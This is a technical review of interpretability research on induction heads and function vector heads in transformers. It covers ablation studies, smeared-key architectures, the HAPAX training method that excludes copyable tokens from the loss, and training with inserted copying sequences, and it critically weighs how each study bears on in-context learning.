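Olsson and colleagues ran more than 50,000 ablations on models with one to six layers, removing one head at a time at many training checkpoints. From the start of the phase change to the end of training, induction heads appeared to account for almost all of the token-loss difference in the attention-only models.

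Ablation measures a head's contribution fairly directly in these models. With the attention patterns fixed, the model's output is nearly a sum of one term per head and one term that depends only on the current token. That last term can't include any gain from earlier context, so all of that gain must come from the heads.

They also looked at how each ablation changed the losses on 10,000 individual tokens. Removing an induction head tended to reverse the phase change's effects on those losses. This is stronger evidence than a lower score, because many kinds of damage could lower a score, but few would reverse a particular pattern across thousands of tokens.

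Removing most of the other heads made the token-loss difference larger. It seems odd that damage should improve in-context learning, but a difference score allows it:

change in token-loss difference = rise in L(50) − rise in L(500)

In a made-up example, a model has a loss of 3.0 nats at position 50 and 2.6 at position 500. Switching off one attention head raises these losses to 3.3 and 2.8. The model is now worse at both positions, but its token-loss difference has risen from 0.4 to 0.5 nats.

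Olsson and colleagues suggest that the damage is smaller late in the text because the model can predict some tokens in two ways. For example, a head might help it predict "York" after "New" from what it learnt in training. Without that head, the model can still copy "York" if "New York" has occurred earlier in the text, which is much more likely by position 500 than by position 50.

The token-loss difference controls for damage that is equal at both positions, because such damage cancels out. If the damage from losing general prediction is greater at position 50, the difference overcorrects for it. Removing a head that helps with both copying and general prediction could then leave the difference unchanged, and the head would appear to play no part in in-context learning.

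Olsson and colleagues leave some exceptions unexplained. In the six-layer attention-only model, removing one head that was not an induction head also had an effect resembling a reversal of the phase change. In a standard six-layer model, removing one of the induction heads moved the score in the opposite direction from removing the others.

Ordinary transformers also contain MLPs, layers that process each position separately, and these make ablations harder to interpret. Removing a head can shift an MLP's input so far that some of its neurons stop working properly, even if the head carried no information they use. Olsson and colleagues regard their ablations as only suggestive for such models. They did none on their large models, partly because of the compute required. The compute needed to ablate every head one at a time grows with model size to the power of 1.33, so a model 1,000 times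 larger needs about 10,000 times as much.

Ablating a head also removes anything it does besides the behaviour researchers named it for. Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, describes a finer test in a comment published with the paper. His team replaced an induction head's attention scores in a two-layer model with a simple rule that attends to the first token and to exact earlier matches. The rule recovered about 65% of the loss that removing the head would have added. Adding matches of two tokens in a row recovered another 10%. About a quarter of the head's benefit therefore came from attention that neither rule describes, and researchers relying on an ordinary ablation would attribute that quarter to induction too.

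### Removing induction heads but sparing function vector heads

Yin and Steinhardt made the largest direct comparison of the two kinds of head. They tested 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters: seven Pythia models, four GPT-2 models and Llama 2. They used 26 tasks to find the function vector heads and another 19 to measure few-shot accuracy, so they did not choose heads by their effect on the test tasks.

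The study defined induction heads and function vector heads as the top 2% of heads on each score. That is about 20 heads in a model with 1,024, but only one in the smallest model, which has 48. In seven of the 12 models, no head was in both groups, and in the others the overlap was 5–15%. The two scores are still related, since in most models the typical head in either group ranks at around the 90th to 95th percentile on the other score.

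Yin and Steinhardt then removed between 1% and 20% of the heads. When they simply took heads from the top of each ranking, removing induction heads reduced few-shot accuracy more than removing random heads did. Removing function vector heads reduced it further, especially in larger models. As they removed more heads, the accuracies for the two types converged, but the two sets of removed heads also overlapped more.

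To separate the effects of induction heads and function vector heads, the researchers repeated the ablations, removing the heads with the highest induction scores but skipping the top 2% of function vector heads, and vice versa. In models with more than 1 billion parameters, removing induction heads reduced accuracy about as much as removing random heads. Removing function vector heads still reduced accuracy considerably, even with the top induction heads in place. The two kinds of head mattered about equally only in the smallest model.

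As a hypothetical example, suppose that removing the top 20 induction heads lowers accuracy by 18 points, and that three of them are also function vector heads. If the researcher keeps those three and removes the next three in the ranking instead, and accuracy falls by only 3 points, then most of the original drop came from the three heads that belong to both groups.

Induction scores and function vector scores correlate, so removing heads with high induction scores also removes more function vector capacity than removing random heads would. Function vector strength is therefore a confounder. A partial correlation would control for it by subtracting the part of the effect that it predicts in a linear fit. Exclusion controls for it experimentally, by keeping the function vector heads running, so it requires neither fitting a line nor removing a trend over training.

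Excluding heads controls for a confounder only as well as the researcher has measured it. The top 2% is an arbitrary cutoff, and many induction heads rank just below it for function vectors. Removing 20% of the heads must therefore still remove some moderately strong function vector heads. This should make induction heads look more important than they are, so it doesn't weaken the finding that they do about as much as random heads.

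Overcontrol is a more serious problem. If some heads use induction to identify the task, they will probably score high on both measures. The exclusion then leaves out of the ablation exactly those heads in which induction contributes to few-shot learning. In the invented example, the three spared heads might matter because they carry a task code or because they combine it with copying, and the ablation can't be used to distinguish the two. Many function vector heads seem to work without induction, since those with low induction scores still matter, but some may depend on it.

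Excluding function vector heads also can't account for every difference between the two rankings. In the seven models without overlap, it doesn't change the top 2% of induction heads, so it can affect the results only when more heads are ablated.

### Why the two measures disagree

The result changes when the measure is the token-loss difference. In Yin and Steinhardt's models with more than 345 million parameters, removing induction heads affected this difference more than removing function vector heads did, though the gap narrowed as the models grew. In models with fewer than 160 million parameters, removing either kind of head did not have much more effect than removing random heads.

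*How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* repeats the exclusion test and finds the same result in all three of its models with about 3 billion parameters. Removing function vector heads harms few-shot performance more than removing induction heads does, while removing induction heads harms the token-loss difference more.

The study also shows where in the text the damage occurs. When the researchers removed 9% of the heads, the effect of losing function vector heads levelled off early in the text. The effect of losing induction heads grew with position, as expected if they copy from the context, because later tokens have more to copy from. Function vector heads still mattered more for late tokens in the ordinary transformer, but induction heads eventually overtook them in the grown and looped models.

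A difference score cancels out any effect that is constant over the text. As an invented example, suppose that removing function vector heads raises the loss by 0.30 nats at both position 50 and position 500, while removing induction heads raises it by 0.05 at position 50 and 0.15 at position 500. The token-loss difference stays the same without the function vector heads and falls by 0.10 without the induction heads, even though removing the function vector heads raises the loss at position 500 by twice as much.

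If function vector heads help the model predict ordinary text even at early tokens, part of the drop in few-shot accuracy when they are switched off may come from general damage to the model. Comparing them with random heads doesn't rule this out, because switching off random heads may do less general damage. A better test would use a control task, or control heads that raise the loss on early tokens by the same amount when switched off.

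Researchers have also added the output of function vector heads instead of removing it. Todd and colleagues did this with GPT-J, and Yin and Steinhardt later inserted the heads' summed outputs while models processed prompts with shuffled answers. In most models, though not Pythia 2.8B, this restored most of the accuracy lost to the shuffling. General damage can't explain an improvement, so these heads do seem to carry information about the task.

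The two tests in the growth and looping study also differ in where the researchers replaced the heads' outputs. In the few-shot test, they replaced them only at the last position of the prompt and while the model generated its answer. In the loss test, they replaced them at every position. A function vector head's score depends on its output at the last position, so the few-shot test removes what that score measures. An induction head might also do useful work earlier in the prompt, for instance when the model processes the examples, and the few-shot test would leave that work intact. This could explain some of the difference between the few-shot and loss results.

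The two measures can move in opposite directions without ablation. During training, the few-shot performance of the study's 3-billion-parameter models rose while their token-loss difference fell, because their predictions improved more for early tokens than for later ones.

### Studies that find induction heads important

The contrary view rests largely on earlier ablations. In *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*, Crosbie and Shutova (2024) removed a small share of the induction heads from Llama-3-8B and InternLM2-20B. Performance on abstract pattern recognition fell by up to about 32%, to near chance, and in-context learning on language tasks also got substantially worse.

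Yin and Steinhardt's first ablations are consistent with this, since removing induction heads without exclusion also hurt their models' performance. They argue that earlier studies credited induction heads with effects that came from heads that do both jobs. That may well explain the results on language tasks, but it is less convincing for abstract patterns, where finding an earlier match and continuing it can be most of what the task requires.

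The choice of tasks probably matters a lot. Only three of the 19 tasks in the growth and looping study's few-shot average are extractive by Yin and Steinhardt's classification, so the average mostly reflects tasks in which the model can't simply copy the answer. Induction heads could be essential for the three extractive tasks and still have little effect on the average.

*How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* finds that larger ablations of induction heads reduce few-shot performance more in grown and looped models than in the ordinary one, even with the top function vector heads left intact. So the finding that pure induction heads hardly matter for few-shot learning may not hold for every way of building a transformer, although function vector heads still matter more in the grown and looped models.

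*Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning* (2025) reports that removing three induction heads improved performance on tasks with simple surface patterns, such as repetition and recursion. On tasks that depend on meaning, the models seemed to compensate for losing some induction heads. But Llama-3.1-8B broke down easily when induction heads were removed, so results from one model or one number of heads may not hold for others.

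### Backup heads and heads that work together

If one head can take over from another, removing them one at a time makes both look unimportant. Suppose two heads can each do all the copying a model needs. The model's score stays the same when either is removed but drops 20 points when both are. Olsson and colleagues point out that the model also rescales its internal vector before computing the output, so when one of two similar heads is missing, the other has a stronger effect. Their single-head ablations could therefore understate the contribution of induction heads as a group.

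Heads that work in sequence produce the opposite error. If copying needs both the previous-token head and the induction head, fully ablating either one removes all 20 points, and the two effects add up to 40. The drop from ablating a head therefore doesn't measure how much that head contributes, and the drops from separate ablations need not add up to 100% of the total effect.

Removing groups of heads avoids the problem with backups, but the groups have to be well chosen. In *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, Wang (2026) used a model's weights to work out which components can pass information to one another, and sorted its heads into communities. Removing one community reduced the model's ability to copy from context by 94.7%. That community contained all five induction heads, but also others, including two that help pick out the right name in a sentence. The result shows that the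 model has little backup outside the community, but not how much of the copying depends on the induction heads alone.

Induction heads may also depend on heads that match more than one earlier token. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) studies sequences in which the next token depends on the previous two or three. When the researchers removed heads whose output reveals which hidden context the model is in, the model predicted the sequences less well and its induction heads became worse at attending to the right tokens. Removing the same number of random heads harmed the predictions much less. Testing only the induction heads would not have shown that their success depends partly on other heads.

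### What a finished model can't reveal about its training

An ablation tests only what a model uses at the checkpoint being ablated. If induction heads are precursors to function vector heads, as Yin and Steinhardt conjecture, removing induction heads at the end of training could have almost no effect, even if function vector heads could never have formed without them.

A large drop doesn't settle the question either, because the rest of the model was trained with the heads in place and hasn't been retrained without them. Olsson and colleagues ablated heads at successive checkpoints and showed that small attention-only models depend on induction heads from the phase change onwards, but each of those ablations was still performed on a model that had already learnt to rely on the heads.

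## What happens when training is changed to prevent or encourage copying?

A model can still learn from examples when its training doesn't encourage copying. Şahin and colleagues trained a 1-billion-parameter model without ever rewarding copying. It copied far less than an ordinary model, and its token-loss difference never jumped, but it did about as well as the ordinary model on few-shot tasks whose answers can't be copied.

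Changing training to prevent copying, unlike switching off heads afterwards, lets the rest of the model develop without the copying mechanism. If the model still learns in context, the mechanism wasn't necessary, at least under those conditions. The researcher also chooses which runs get the change, so a shared trend or lucky initial weights can't explain a difference that recurs across many pairs of runs.

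The change may have side effects, however. A fair comparison would keep four other things equal:

- the compute, because a model that trains for longer gets better at most things
- the text that the model reads, including its order
- the number of tokens that count towards the loss, since only these tell the model how to change its weights
- the final loss, because a difference in few-shot accuracy might otherwise just reflect general ability

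Experiments on copying can hardly satisfy all four conditions. Copying lowers the loss, so a model that can't copy will have a higher loss after the same training. Training it for longer might bring its loss down to the same level, but would also use more compute.

### Smeared keys

The first such experiment changed the architecture. An ordinary induction head needs an earlier head to record which token came before each position. Olsson and colleagues built this information into the keys, the vectors that determine which positions a head attends to. In their smeared-key model, each head mixes the key at every position with the key at the position before:

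new key at position j = σ(α) × key(j) + (1 − σ(α)) × key(j − 1)

Each head learns its own α during training, and σ turns it into a share between 0 and 1. If the share is 0.3, the key at "Okafor" in "Doctor Okafor" is 30% its own and 70% that of "Doctor". When "Doctor" occurs again, a query for "Doctor" best matches the key at "Okafor", so the head can copy that name with only one layer.

If induction heads are the main source of the gain from context, one-layer models with smeared keys should go through the phase change, and deeper models might go through it sooner. If the heads are only one of several sources, only part of the gain should shift to the new point in training. Olsson and colleagues found that the one-layer model with smeared keys developed the gain that ordinary one-layer models lack, and the two-layer model developed it earlier than usual. In both cases, the gain moved together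 with the induction heads, which matches the first prediction.

This result weakens the most worrying alternative explanation, that the phase change happens when a model learns to combine layers in general, because a one-layer model has no layers to combine. But smeared keys give every head information about the preceding token, and copying isn't the only use for it. A head could now react to "New York" differently from "York", and so use the context better without copying anything. One possible control would mix in the key from five positions earlier instead of the preceding one. This would add the same number of parameters but wouldn't help a head find the token that followed "Doctor".

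The experiment also shows only that, in small models, induction heads are sufficient for a jump in in-context learning. Larger models have many other ways of using context, and Olsson and colleagues say they have only correlational evidence that induction heads account for most in-context learning in those models.

### Holding part of the circuit fixed

Smeared keys give the model one part of an induction head ready-made. *What Needs to Go Right for an Induction Head?* (2024), by Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues, supplies such parts more systematically in small transformers trained on artificial data. The researchers "clamp" chosen activations, holding them at set values throughout training while the rest of the model learns. If the model learns to copy much sooner with one part supplied, the lack of that part was probably delaying it.

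Clamping experiments identified three parts that interact to produce the phase change. One links each token to the token before it, another finds the match, and the third copies the result to the output. None is much use for copying without the others, which helps explain why the improvement is so sudden. Clamping is a more precise test than comparing when changes occur during training, because the researcher decides when each part becomes available. However, the artificial task could be solved by matching and copying, so the experiment explains how induction heads form but not what else they are needed for.

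In later work from the same group, *Strategy Coopetition explains the emergence and transience of in-context learning*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues ask why in-context learning emerges at all if the model later loses it. Their answer, as Şahin and colleagues summarise it, is that competing strategies can reuse induction heads. A head may therefore outlast the strategy that first used it, so finding induction heads in a model doesn't establish what the model uses them for.

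### Training without a reward for copying

Şahin and colleagues left the architecture alone and changed which tokens count towards the loss. They call their method HAPAX, after *hapax legomena*, the linguists' term for words that occur only once in a text. A token at position j doesn't count if it is copyable, that is, if there is an earlier position i with

token(i − 1) = token(j − 1) and token(i) = token(j)

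In the text "Doctor Okafor phoned, so Doctor Okafor met Doctor Lund", the second "Okafor" doesn't count toward the loss because "Doctor Okafor" has already occurred. The second "Doctor" still counts because it repeats only a single word, and "Lund" counts too. The model reads every token, but training doesn't adjust its weights based on how well it predicted the second "Okafor".

HAPAX removes the reward for copying and also trains the model to avoid it, which matters when interpreting its results. The method leaves out of the loss every token that the copying rule would predict correctly, so whenever the rule makes a prediction about a token that counts, the prediction is wrong. At "Lund", for example, the rule would predict "Okafor".

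The standard and HAPAX models used the same settings, initial seed and training text. Both trained for 19,900 steps on 41.7 billion tokens, of which 13.2 billion (31.7%) didn't count for the HAPAX model. It therefore learnt from fewer tokens. To check whether this mattered, the researchers trained a third model for 5,000 steps, leaving out the same number of tokens per text but choosing them at random. After 5,000 steps, the three models compared as follows:

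| Tokens left out of the loss | Accuracy on repeated random tokens | Loss on new text (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 93.7% | 2.67 |
| Random tokens | 93.5% | 2.70 |
| Copyable tokens (HAPAX) | 13.3% | 3.76 |

Leaving out random tokens made almost no difference, so the decline in copying comes from which tokens HAPAX leaves out. The control is well chosen, but its training stopped about a quarter of the way through the full run.

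The HAPAX model's loss is 1.09 nats higher than the standard model's. If copyable tokens account for the whole gap and are as common in the test text as in training, the HAPAX model's loss on them is about 3.4 nats higher on average. That would mean it typically gives these tokens about one thirtieth of the probability that the standard model does.

By the end of training, the HAPAX model's accuracy on repeated random tokens was 66% below the standard model's. It had been 86% below after 5,000 steps, so the model seems to have learned some copying later despite the change in training. Of the extractive tasks where the two models differed significantly, it did worse on all but one. When the task was to pick the first of three words, its accuracy was 19.1%, against 94.9% for the standard model. Picking one of the three at random would give 33%, so the HAPAX model may well be avoiding words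 it has just seen.

### Few-shot tasks that don't need copying

The researchers then tested both models on 34 abstractive tasks with five examples each. Average accuracy was 20.6% for the standard model and 19.5% for the HAPAX model. The HAPAX model did better on 13 of the 22 tasks where the difference was significant. (An earlier version of the paper counted 13 of 21.) Both models did better with five examples than with one on most tasks, so the extra examples helped.

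When no example had the same answer as the query, so that copying couldn't help, the HAPAX model was ahead on 26 of the 28 tasks with a significant difference. Average accuracies, in percent, were:

| Type of task | Standard model | HAPAX model | Standard model, right answer excluded | HAPAX model, right answer excluded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letters and word length (8 tasks) | 28.6 | 27.3 | 25.7 | 31.7 |
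| Word forms and meanings (4) | 30.3 | 39.8 | 30.3 | 39.9 |
| Knowledge (11) | 18.1 | 18.8 | 12.4 | 21.4 |
| Translating words (8) | 4.3 | 6.1 | 4.3 | 6.1 |
| Whole sentences (3) | 39.2 | 9.4 | 4.7 | 18.1 |
| All 34 tasks | 20.6 | 19.5 | 15.1 | 22.1 |

The 26 of 28 result is weaker evidence for HAPAX than it looks, because excluding the right answer from the examples favours a model that has learnt not to copy. Suppose the task is to classify film reviews as positive or negative, and all five examples are negative. A model that avoids repetition will tend to answer "positive", which is always right under this rule, whether or not it has understood the review. On the sentiment task, the HAPAX model's accuracy rose from 17.4% to 36.8% when the right answer was missing from the examples, and that of a larger version with 2.8 billion parameters rose from 28.8% to 86.7%. Removing examples of the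 right class should not make a model so much better at classifying reviews, so most of this increase probably comes from its tendency to avoid repeating labels.

The fairest comparison uses the four tasks on word forms and meanings and the eight translation tasks, because their answers rarely recur and excluding those that do changes almost nothing. The HAPAX model does significantly better than the standard model on eight of these 12 tasks, and the other four show no significant difference. It puts 78.2% of verbs into the past tense correctly, compared with 55.3% for the standard model.

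Avoiding repetition may help even here, because the answer to an earlier example is nearly always wrong for the new item and the standard model tends to repeat itself. When both models continued short passages of text, another language model rated 84% of the standard model's continuations as not fluent. The HAPAX model's lead therefore isn't good evidence that it learns better from examples. But its results show that a model can acquire abstractive in-context learning with much less copying and little loss of accuracy on such tasks.

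The timing also suggests that models don't need the jump in token-loss difference to learn abstractive tasks. In two additional runs of each kind, the standard model's token-loss difference peaked at step 1,600, but its accuracy on abstractive tasks, with the right answer excluded, stayed below 3% until step 3,000, about 3 billion tokens later. The HAPAX models had no such jump, yet their accuracy began to rise at the same time. If the jump were necessary, their accuracy should have risen later or not at all.

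### The token-loss difference without copyable tokens

The token-loss difference gives very different results for the same models. In the additional runs, it rose to 0.45 nats in the standard models and then settled at 0.42. In the HAPAX models, it stayed near zero until step 1,800 and then became negative, meaning they predicted late tokens worse than early ones. This makes sense because there is more earlier text to repeat by position 500, so more of the tokens there are presumably copyable, and the HAPAX models predict copyable tokens badly.

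Şahin and colleagues found that on texts where neither of the two tokens is copyable, the standard model's score rose gradually and was statistically indistinguishable from the HAPAX model's. The HAPAX model's losses on these texts were lower at both positions.

The jump in the ordinary token-loss difference seems to come almost entirely from copyable tokens. This supports Olsson and colleagues' claim about their own measure but makes the claim much less general. Induction heads would explain the jump because it consists mostly of copying, and this would provide little evidence about other kinds of few-shot tasks.

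The new measure has its own bias, because the researchers select texts by the token that the model has to predict. Suppose that "Dursley" has always followed "Mrs" so far, and that an ideal predictor gives "Dursley" a probability of 70% the next time. The measure keeps the text only if some other word follows. The predictor's loss on those texts is at least 1.2 nats (−ln 0.3), and a model that ignored the earlier mentions might do better, so sensible use of the context can look like a mistake. This probably happens more often at position 500, where more tokens have occurred before, and it could hide part of a sudden improvement in the standard model.

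Selecting texts by the preceding token would avoid this. If the 49th token is new to the text, the copying rule makes no prediction about the 50th. The researcher could do the same at position 500 and see whether the score still rises gradually. Selecting this way would also exclude fewer cases where a good predictor is merely unlucky.

### A stricter version does worse

The exact rule misses near-repetitions. For example, the model has different tokens for "National" at the start of a text and "National" after a space, but represents them by similar vectors. A stricter version of HAPAX leaves out a token if both it and the token before it are similar to an earlier pair. Tokens count as similar if their vectors have a cosine similarity above 0.3, where 1 means they point in the same direction. The two versions of "National" score 0.84. This version leaves out 52.5% of tokens.

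The stricter model's accuracy on repeated random tokens was 89% lower than the standard model's. Its average accuracy on abstractive tasks was 10.9%, about half the standard model's, and it did better on only seven of the 24 tasks with a significant difference. When the examples excluded the right answer, it did better on 16 of 26, but its average accuracy was still lower, at 12.8% against 15.1%.

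One possible explanation is that looser copying helps a model acquire abstractive abilities, and the first version of HAPAX left enough of it intact. Another is that the stricter rule removes too much useful text. A cosine similarity of 0.3 is low, and each token has on average about four others within that range, many of which must be different words. The researchers favour the second explanation and treat the stricter version as a stress test. They note that it names 29.1% of capitals correctly, almost the same as the standard model (29.6%), and translates words better.

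Training another model with 52.5% of tokens left out at random would help decide between the two explanations. If that model did as badly on abstractive tasks, the reduced training signal would explain the decline.

### Weaker induction heads, but not none

HAPAX reduces the number of strong induction heads but doesn't eliminate them. Şahin and colleagues report on the project's website that 12 of 128 heads in the standard model reached a prefix-matching score above 80% at some point in training, compared with one in the HAPAX model. Six of the HAPAX model's ten strongest prefix-matching heads made the right token less likely, compared with two of the ten strongest in the standard model. The HAPAX heads still find the earlier match, but many of them seem to help the model avoid repeating it.

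An experiment on an untrained model suggests why the attention pattern survives. The researchers took the output of the fourth layer of the standard model after 5,000 training steps. This layer contains a previous-token head, and no induction heads had formed in it or any earlier layer. They inserted the output into the same model before any training. The highest induction score among the later heads rose from 0.076 to 0.122, although these heads still had random weights. The effect is small, but the heads that responded most were also among the strongest prefix-matching heads in the fully trained model. Some later heads may therefore drift towards prefix matching once a model has previous-token heads, even without any reward for copying.

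HAPAX therefore can't show what would happen without any induction heads. Function vector heads formed in the HAPAX model, and ablations showed that they mattered for abstractive tasks. This is evidence against the idea that these heads can develop only after the usual sudden growth of many strong induction heads. It is consistent with a weaker version of Yin and Steinhardt's conjecture, in which one strong induction head or several weak ones are enough as a first stage.

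Both models also depend on previous-token heads. Removing the top two brought the standard model's accuracy close to zero, while the HAPAX model's accuracy fell more gradually as more of these heads were removed. Previous-token heads are the first half of the induction circuit, and the experiment does not show whether abstractive in-context learning needs that half.

Before settling on HAPAX, Şahin and colleagues tried to prevent induction heads more directly, and their failures are instructive:

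- They added a penalty for prefix-matching attention, measured on random repeated tokens. The model learnt to satisfy the penalty on those sequences and went on copying in natural text.
- They measured the same penalty on the training text itself. Prefix-matching scores fell, but the model could still copy random tokens. Its heads attended to a neighbouring position and obtained the information from there.
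- In a smaller model, they reset the weights of any head whose score rose above 0.3. The model ended up with about three times as many induction heads as an ordinary one.

A model with a low induction score may therefore still be able to copy. This also makes the penalty in Aoyama and Wilcox's study of human reading harder to interpret, since their models might also have learned to copy despite it. Anyone who trains a model without induction heads should check that it can no longer copy.

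The main results come from one run of each kind, which limits what the accuracy figures can show. The significance tests compare the two models item by item, so they show that these two models differ, not that the two training methods would differ again with other seeds. The absent jump, the scarcity of strong induction heads and the timing of abstractive learning all recurred in two additional pairs of runs, although these used different hardware and stopped after 18,000 steps. These effects are large, so they are unlikely to be due to chance. The 1.1-point gap in average accuracy between the two main models, however, could easily come from the seed.

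The single pair of 2.8-billion-parameter models provides some evidence that the result isn't limited to smaller models. The HAPAX model averaged 25.2% on abstractive tasks, compared with 23.0% for the other model, and did better on 19 of the 27 tasks where the difference was significant. But 2.8 billion parameters is still small, and these models were trained on 52.4 billion tokens, far fewer than most models of that size today.

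### Removing a broader kind of pattern

*Parallel Structures in Pre-training Data Yield In-Context Learning* (2024), by Yanda Chen and colleagues, proposes that parallel structures in ordinary text could teach a model to learn from examples, if exact repetition doesn't. A parallel structure is a pair of phrases in the same text that follow a similar template, such as "Lima is the capital of Peru" and, later, "Oslo is the capital of Norway". The researchers detected such pairs by checking whether training on one phrase made the other easier to predict.

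Removing parallel structures from the training data lowered few-shot accuracy by 51%, compared with 2% for random removal. Accuracy still fell when exact repetitions of word sequences were excluded. Like the random tokens in the HAPAX experiment, the random removal is a control, and it shows that the amount of missing text didn't cause the larger drop.

The two studies are largely consistent, since HAPAX removes the practice in copying but leaves much of the practice in following a template. In the sentence about Oslo, it excludes most of "is the capital of" from the loss because those word pairs have already occurred, but it still includes "Norway". Training therefore still rewards the model for inferring from the first sentence what kind of word comes next.

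This remains a conjecture until someone trains models from scratch with both interventions. Parallel structures may also be common in particular kinds of text, such as lists and reference works, so removing them could make the model worse at those kinds of text in general, including the kind that few-shot prompts resemble. To separate this effect from weaker in-context learning, a researcher could compare the models' zero-shot accuracy on the same items, and their losses on the first lines of lists, before any pattern has formed.

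### Adding text that rewards copying

*Induction Signatures Are Not Enough* reports the opposite intervention. The researchers mixed short sequences of random tokens into ordinary training text to encourage copying, a method they call Bi-Induct. Each sequence has 20 random tokens, then a space, then the same 20 tokens again. They tested three versions, shown here with five tokens:

- forward copying: A B C D E – A B C D E
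- backward copying: A B C D E – E D C B A
- a mixture, with a coin flip deciding the direction each time

At the start of training, the researchers inserted such a sequence before half of the natural texts. They lowered this share steadily to zero by the end, so over the whole run an average of one text in four had a sequence before it. They trained models with 130 million, 500 million and 1 billion parameters, and gave all models of a given size the same number of updates and the same compute.

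On 14 standard few-shot benchmarks, the extra copying practice made almost no difference. At 1 billion parameters, for instance, the mixed version scored 24.3 and the ordinary model 24.2. On 19 simpler tasks, such as capitalising a word or choosing one from a list, the versions performed similarly at the two smaller sizes, but the ordinary model was clearly better at 1 billion parameters.

The researchers conclude that stronger signs of induction don't necessarily mean better in-context learning. Results from their smaller models support this. With copying practice, the 130-million-parameter model had five heads with a positive induction score instead of three, and its first strong heads appeared about three layers closer to the input, but its few-shot performance didn't improve.

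The largest models don't support the conclusion in the same way, because the intervention didn't strengthen induction in them. The ordinary model had 12 heads with a positive score, compared with six in the model trained on forward copying, and its early peaks were higher. So at the one size where few-shot performance differed clearly, the ordinary model performed better and also had broader induction activity. This is only a correlation across a few models, but it hardly shows that induction is unimportant.

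Models trained with inserted sequences predicted new text worse than models trained without them, despite equal compute. The gap in loss, converted from perplexity, was 0.17–0.18 nats for the smallest models, 0.11–0.13 for the middle size and about 0.06 for the largest. The inserted sequences take the place of natural text, which the researchers acknowledge may explain part of their results. A further control could insert 41 non-repeating random tokens, which would displace as much natural text without teaching the model to copy.

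Backward copying partly serves this purpose, since it replaces about as much natural text and hardly strengthened backward-copying heads. Their scores never exceeded about 0.04, even in models trained on reversed sequences. The architecture may explain why. To continue "E D C" with "B", a head would have to identify the earlier "B" by the fact that "C" came after it, but the vector at "B" can't contain that information because the model reads from left to right. A head could instead attend to the earlier "C" and retrieve the identity of the token before it, which a previous-token head has already stored there. A score based on attention to "B" would miss this method, so a low score doesn't mean that the model can't copy backwards.

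### Do the additional heads do any work?

The researchers also removed the strongest induction head in each layer. The table shows the percent change in average score on the 19 simpler tasks, relative to the intact model. In each cell, the first figure is for removing induction heads and the second is for removing the same number of random heads.

| Training text | 130 million parameters | 500 million parameters | 1 billion parameters |
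|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text only | −22.6 / +17.0 | −14.6 / −4.2 | −19.5 / −4.0 |
| With forward copying | −4.9 / +7.3 | −10.3 / +3.8 | −14.5 / −2.6 |
| With backward copying | −5.3 / +5.3 | −8.3 / −1.2 | −12.9 / +0.7 |
| With a mixture of both | −19.2 / 0.0 | −12.5 / 0.0 | −8.7 / −4.0 |

Removing induction heads hurt performance more than removing random heads in every model. The drop was largest in the models trained on ordinary text. *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough* takes this to mean that ordinary training makes a model rely on a few heads, while copying practice creates spare heads that can take over.

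That explanation is plausible, but the results of removing random heads complicate it. Removing them raised the smallest ordinary model's score by 17%, which suggests that the scores are noisy. Subtracting the effect of removing random heads also changes the ranking at 500 million parameters. The net drop there is 10.4 points for ordinary text, 14.1 for forward copying and 12.5 for the mixture, so the ordinary model no longer depends most on its induction heads. It still does at the other two sizes.

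The researchers also did not spare heads that doubled as function vector heads, so the drops may partly reflect lost task information. Repeating the test with those heads left in place, and separately on extractive and abstractive tasks, would show whether practice at copying changes how much a model relies on induction itself.
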